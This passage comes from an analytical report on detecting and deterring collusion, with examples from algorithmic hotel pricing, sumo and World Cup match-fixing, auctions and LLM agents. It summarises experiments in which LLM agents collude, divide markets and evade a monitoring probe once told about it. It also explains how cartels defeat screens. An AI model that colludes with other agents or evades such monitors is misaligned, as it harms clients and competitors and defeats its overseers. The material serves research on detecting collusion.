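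The case concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, Cendyn, whose program used the combined data to recommend room rates. According to the complaint, the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2019, their room revenue rose by about 22 percent while occupancy fell by 8 percent.

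A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement among the hotels. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision. It found the price increases especially suspicious because casino hotels profit from guests who gamble, so a hotel with empty rooms has an extra reason to cut its rates. The court also found that the alleged sharing of private data supported the claim of an agreement, and that the hotels' power to override the software did not defeat it.

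At this stage, a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible. The ruling therefore does not establish that the hotels colluded or that the software worked as alleged, and the guests will need stronger evidence later.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of price fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas casino hotels and the same software company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a pattern emerging in which claims can proceed if rivals allegedly gave private data to a software company that pooled it to recommend prices, and courts tend to dismiss them otherwise. The two outcomes may therefore differ partly because of what each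 complaint alleged and partly because of how each court read the law.

Using the same software does not by itself establish collusion. Critics of the lawsuit asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with identical pricing formulas, and the Third Circuit distinguished such use from pooling private data to set prices. The same reasoning applies to firms whose agents run on the same model, so an investigator should find out what data each agent receives and whether a rival supplied it.

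### When colluders know about the test

A screen can become less effective once colluders know how it works, as Kawai and Nakabayashi found with Japanese bidders. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with LLM agents without changing the probe or its threshold.

| What the agents knew | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | 87% |
| A monitor was reading their messages and activations | 71% |
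| As above, and colluders had instructions to evade it | 55% |

Most of the loss came from a drop in scores for honest agents as well as colluders. False alarms therefore fell almost to zero, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. An operator should recheck the threshold whenever agents learn something new about the monitor. The experiment did not include agents trained to defeat the probe, and such agents may be much harder to catch.

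Some tests are costly to evade. A firm whose costs the auditor knows, for example, can pass a regret audit only by pricing more competitively, which also reduces the harm. The spread of bids is a poor test once firms know about it, because a cartel can add a little random variation to its losing bids at almost no cost.

Investigators can also apply new tests to old records, since a cartel cannot change bids it has already submitted. This works best if the buyer keeps every bid, including the losing ones, and if nobody outside the investigation could have altered the files.

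Keeping the details of a screen secret can help, and is reasonable when an organisation is choosing whom to investigate. Before imposing a penalty, however, the organisation should disclose enough of the evidence for the accused to offer an innocent explanation and for someone independent to check it. Sōkokurai's lawyers complained that the association had told him which bouts it considered fixed without showing him the statements against him, so he could not point out their contradictions.

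## Rules that leave less room for implicit transfers

An organiser who can change the rules can discourage exchanges of favours instead of having to catch every one. Agents trade favours when a favour helps the receiver more than it hurts the giver, when the two are likely to meet again, when each can see what the other did, and when neither would gain by reporting the other. A rule can weaken any of these conditions, though it usually burdens honest agents too.

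### Smoother prizes

Sumo wrestlers could gain by trading wins because the eighth win in a tournament was worth far more than the others. If the total value of the 15 possible wins were spread evenly, each would be worth $10,600. Throwing a bout would then cost the loser $5,300, the same amount the winner would gain. The favour threshold would rise from 0.27 to 1, so even the most patient wrestlers would gain nothing by trading wins.

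But jumps in value are hard to remove, because they make late matches exciting and a prize such as a place in the next round can't be divided. In World Cup groups of four, a team that has already qualified gives up almost nothing by losing its last match. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, simulated the format that FIFA, football's governing body, used until 2022. In 27 percent of the simulated last-round matches, one team's fate was already settled and the other's was not, so the first team could have lost on purpose without changing its own fate. In 2022, Brazil had already qualified when it changed ten players and lost to Cameroon, which still had a chance of qualifying. A team may have a good reason to rest players, but doing so would also hide a deliberate defeat.

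Reducing the number of teams that qualify does not solve the problem. Csató and Gyimesi cite Vong's (2017) result that a multi-stage tournament always leaves room for manipulation if more than one team advances from a group. If only one advances, more teams reach the last round with nothing to play for.

### Simultaneous final matches

At the 1982 World Cup, Algeria had already played its last group match when West Germany met Austria, so both teams knew that a narrow West German win would send them through and eliminate Algeria. West Germany took a 1–0 lead, and both teams then seemed to stop competing. FIFA responded by having the last matches in each group start at the same time, so that teams no longer know the other result in advance.

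This does not help when one result suits both teams whatever happens elsewhere. If two teams have four points each and the other two have one each, a draw between the leaders sends both through. In the simulations, only 1.1 percent of last-round matches were of this kind, or about one match in every five or six tournaments.

In another 2 percent or so, both teams had good reason to protect a draw, even though it did not guarantee that they would advance. Before playing Poland in 2022, Argentina had a 72 percent chance of advancing with a goalless draw, 100 percent with a win and none with a defeat. Attacking could therefore raise its chance by 28 percentage points or lower it by 72, but Argentina still won 2–0.

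The 2026 World Cup format partly undid the 1982 reform. FIFA had first approved 16 groups of three, in which one team rests on the last day while the other two know what result they need. After strong criticism of the risk of collusion, it chose 12 groups of four, as *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) recounts. The top two in each group advance, along with the eight best third-placed teams. *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (2023) points out that these third-placed teams cannot all play at the same time, so some know the scores they have to beat.

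Austria and Algeria were in this position on 27 June 2026. *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* (Skretta, 2026) reports that a draw would send both teams through, while a win for either would let Iran advance. Iran had played a day earlier, as *Austria, Algeria defy controversial format to deliver WC thriller* (Oman Observer) notes. Algeria also had a reason not to win, because the second-placed team would face Spain, the European champions, and the third-placed team would face Switzerland.

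Algeria and Austria were level at 2–2 in the closing minutes, and Algeria looked content to let time run out. Algeria scored in the 93rd minute, and Austria equalised three minutes later. In Reuters' *Rangnick dismisses collusion talk after Austria, Algeria play out six-goal thriller* (2026), Austria's coach cites those goals as proof that there was no agreement. They are good evidence against a firm agreement, since Algeria's goal nearly eliminated Austria, but they do not rule out some restraint earlier in the match.

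FIFA found no evidence of manipulation at the tournament. The Group of Copenhagen, a network that monitors sports integrity, issued seven notices about possible betting irregularities, according to Jamaica Observer's *Watchdog raises World Cup match manipulation concerns; FIFA says tournament was clean* (2026). Neither finding is much evidence for or against convenient draws, because teams can hold back without anyone betting on the match.

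Csató and Gyimesi describe a study by Medina (2026) in which uncompetitive final group matches nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026. The main causes were the qualifying places for third-placed teams and a new rule that separates teams level on points by their head-to-head result. Teams that benefit from a draw also draw more often in practice. This does not prove that the two teams have an understanding, because a team that needs only one point has reason to play defensively regardless of what its opponent does.

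Medina proposes that only the top two in each group should advance, with the best group winners skipping a round. This removes the comparison between third-placed teams and gives strong teams a reason to keep winning. Rules can also make it harder to predict which result would suit both teams. For the abandoned three-team groups, Stronka (2024) found that random tie-breaking and a match order that depends on earlier results would cut the expected number of matches open to collusion from 5.5 to 0.26. However, luck would eliminate some teams, and fans and broadcasters would find it harder to plan.

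### Changing partners

If agents draw a random partner from a pool each round, an agent that does a favour may wait a long time for repayment. With n agents in the pool, the weight an agent puts on its next meeting with the same partner is

δ / [(n − 1)(1 − δ) + δ]

and the exchange can last only if this is at least c/b, the cost of a favour divided by its benefit.

| Agents in the pool | Chance of the same partner next round | Weight on the next meeting, δ = 0.9 | Weight on the next meeting, δ = 0.98 |
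|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.4% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

A favour that takes 2 from the giver and brings the recipient 10 needs a weight of 0.2. With a δ of 0.9, a pool of 50 agents is enough to end the exchange, but with a δ of 0.98 it takes about 200. Favours are harder to stop when the giver loses little relative to what the recipient gains. A kind review that takes 1 from the reviewer and brings the recipient 20 needs a weight of only 0.05, so it would survive in a pool of 50 even with a δ of 0.9.

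Rotation also works less well if agents track favours as a group, as sumo stables seem to have done. Suppose the 50 agents belong to five companies of ten, and an agent can return a favour to any member of the company that helped it. With a δ of 0.9, the weight rises from 0.16 to about 0.65. The organiser should therefore count the companies as well as the agents.

Hiding identities can stop agents from recognising a partner who owes them a favour, but it fails if they can identify each other in other ways, as members of reviewer rings do by sharing the titles of their papers. The organiser still needs to know who everyone is. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), describe Russian oil and gas auctions that required at least two registered bidders. Many auctions with exactly two ended after a single bid, and many of the bidders in them never won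 anything. Some firms had apparently registered twice or arranged for somebody else to register.

The main drawback of rotation is that it separates good partners. Suppose two agents who know each other produce $1,000 of value per job and strangers produce $950, while collusion costs the client $400 on each job it affects. Even if rotation ends all collusion, it is worthwhile only when more than one job in eight is collusive. Assigning only half the jobs at random sacrifices less value and gives investigators a baseline, but it does little to deter collusion. Old partners would still meet every other round on average, so with a discount factor δ of 0.9, the weight on their next meeting would fall only from 0.9 to about 0.82.

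### Publishing less about bids and bidders

Publishing bidders' names and bids helps a ring check that its members kept their promises. Marshall and Marx show how secrecy can help a member cheat. In many rings, only the winning member has to pay the others. If the auctioneer does not reveal who has registered, a member can bid under a second name and win the item without paying the others. A ring that expects this has to change its scheme or give up. The same should be true of rings that trade favours instead of money, since a firm that wins under another name does not appear to owe anyone a return favour.

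In American auctions of radio spectrum, firms bidding hundreds of millions of dollars used the last three digits of their bids to signal to each other. The auctioneer can prevent this by accepting only round numbers, which costs honest bidders almost nothing.

Delaying publication is a compromise. In Lee's four-firm pricing market, a δ of 0.54 was enough to deter a price cut when rivals responded after one period. If rivals needed four periods to identify the firm that cut its price, deterrence would require a δ of about 0.86. Delay helps less when the cheated firm can identify the cheater itself, as in an auction with only two bidders.

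Marshall and Marx expect secrecy to work best against rings that form for a single auction. Members of large cartels, such as the citric acid producers, deal with each other in many ways and have other means of checking on one another.

Secrecy also makes it easier for an auctioneer to favour a friend. Automating the auction reduces this risk, but taxpayers and losing bidders still have a legitimate interest in seeing how officials spend public money. Outsiders also need data. Villamil and Kertész could not have searched the Philippine tenders for recurrent losers if the government had kept the bidders' names secret. A buyer can send the full record to a competition authority at once and publish it later, so investigators can screen it before the firms can check on each other.

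A seller that has to publish every bid and reserve price can still change its prices. In *Full Surplus Extraction from Colluding Bidders* (Larionov, 2023), such a seller gets buyers to bid even when the item is worth less to them than the reserve price, by offering worse terms in future if any of them abstain. Real firms may refuse to buy at a loss, however. The result also covers only schemes in which all buyers behave alike, so it does not show that the seller could defeat bid rotation.

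### Rewards for reporting and forfeited deposits

Colluders sometimes betray each other without any reward. In 1985, three companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win a government timber sale and share the logs with the other two. Astoria won but never shared the logs. Marshall and Marx report that the head of one of the cheated companies became the government's prime witness.

Leniency programmes encourage colluders to confess by reducing or waiving punishment for the first to do so. Because only the first benefits, a colluder has reason to confess as soon as it suspects that a partner might.

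*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting scheme for embodied agents, which are AI systems that control machines such as robots or vehicles. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the agents it exposes lose their deposits. In simulations and tests with real machines, the scheme brought performance close to the level without collusion.

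The reward has to be large. Suppose two agents with a δ of 0.9 trade favours that cost 2 and bring 10. By the earlier formula, continuing the exchange is worth about 37 to the agent whose turn it is to give, so a smaller reward would not tempt it to report the other. The deposit also has to be at least as large as the reward. Otherwise two agents could stage a favour, have one report the other and split the profit. With a reward of 100, every agent, including the honest ones, would have to lock up ten times the value of a favour.

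Rewards also encourage false accusations. Liu and colleagues therefore require a second deposit from anyone who makes a report, which the agent loses if the report turns out to be invalid. Suppose the reward is 100 and the manager wrongly accepts 20 percent of false reports. A false accuser expects to lose money if the reporting deposit is more than 25. But a large deposit also discourages real witnesses:

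| Share of true reports the manager accepts | Largest deposit at which a colluder still gains by reporting |
|---|---|
| 60% | 58 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 40% | 5 |

At 60 percent, any deposit between 25 and 58 deters false accusers without putting off real witnesses, but at 40 percent no deposit does both. This is a serious problem for reporting implicit transfers, because an agent that lost on purpose without exchanging any messages has little evidence to submit. The Sōkokurai case shows that leniency can also carry the risk of false accusations, since his accuser had received a lighter punishment than wrestlers who denied everything.

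Colluders can respond by requiring each member to put up a deposit, which it loses if it reports the group. If each agent in the example puts up 50, the reward for reporting has to exceed 87. A ban on payments helps because the deposits are explicit transfers, which an organiser may find. Liu and colleagues also use encryption to hide who made a report, but a colluder with only one partner will know who reported it.

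### Written instructions and enforced rules for LLM agents

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcing a rule with simply telling LLM agents not to collude. Pairs of agents ran competing firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. Earlier research had found that such agents divide the market, each specialising in different goods.

Some pairs of agents received no rule, and some received a written ban on collusion. For others, a separate program monitored the market results and imposed penalties that the agents could read about in advance. The program did not directly change the agents' decisions. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

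Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs without a rule to 5.6 percent with enforcement, and the average severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The difference is too large to be chance, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement. But both the penalties and the scores relied on market results, so the agents may have learned to avoid the patterns the program measured, and might have found other ways to help each other in a longer test.

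Written instructions had a much stronger effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where agents set prices. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05. These prices were close to the cost of production and below the competitive level, so the agents earned less than honest competitors would have.

The two experiments used different models, instructions and markets, so they do not conflict directly. Their results may differ because an agent can obey a ban on price collusion by charging less, but may not recognise specialising in one product as collusion. An instruction that names the forbidden behaviour might work better, though neither experiment tested this. Competing goals also matter. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, pressure to keep margins high outweighed the monitor's warning.

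An instruction is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one and test its effect on prices and profits instead of assuming that it works. Where the stakes are high, the operator should also enforce the rule, after checking that honest agents can follow it. Cahyono's agents, for example, could not accept correct work without breaking a rule until he let them send complete logs.

Enforcement requires authority over all the agents involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, systems where several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments without a central authority. A company can fine or replace its own agents, and a marketplace can demand deposits from everyone who joins. On the open internet, a company may control only its own agent's instructions and training, and whom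 that agent deals with.

### Whether to allow payments

A ban on payments makes collusion less profitable, but some colluders switch to favours, which are harder to see. The ban helps the seller only if it reduces collusion.

In an experiment by Agranov and Yariv, the seller's revenue fell sharply when bidders who could already talk could also send each other money. But nobody in the experiment risked punishment for a payment, so revenue might fall less in a real market where payments are recorded.

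A colluding ring that fears leaving a record can keep trading favours even after payments become legal and visible, so lifting the ban only adds to its options. The benefit is that honest agents can pay each other openly instead of trading favours that look suspicious. Suppose this reduces the share of honest pairs that a screen flags from 5 percent to 1 percent, while the screen still flags 80 percent of colluding pairs. If one pair in a hundred colludes, the share of flagged pairs that are colluding rises from 14 to 45 percent.

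The choice should therefore depend on whom the exchange harms. If two teams in the same company swap tasks without harming anyone else, recorded payments are better than a ban, because the work can go to whoever does it best and everyone can see the price. In auctions, matches and peer review, the exchange usually harms outsiders, so the ban should stay.

Subcontracts between rival bidders need a more specific rule, because they can reward a firm for losing but can also lower the buyer's costs. The buyer can allow them on condition that the winner discloses the subcontractor, the price and any competing quotes. The winner could still reward a losing bidder with a subcontract at the market price, but disclosure makes an inflated price much easier to detect.
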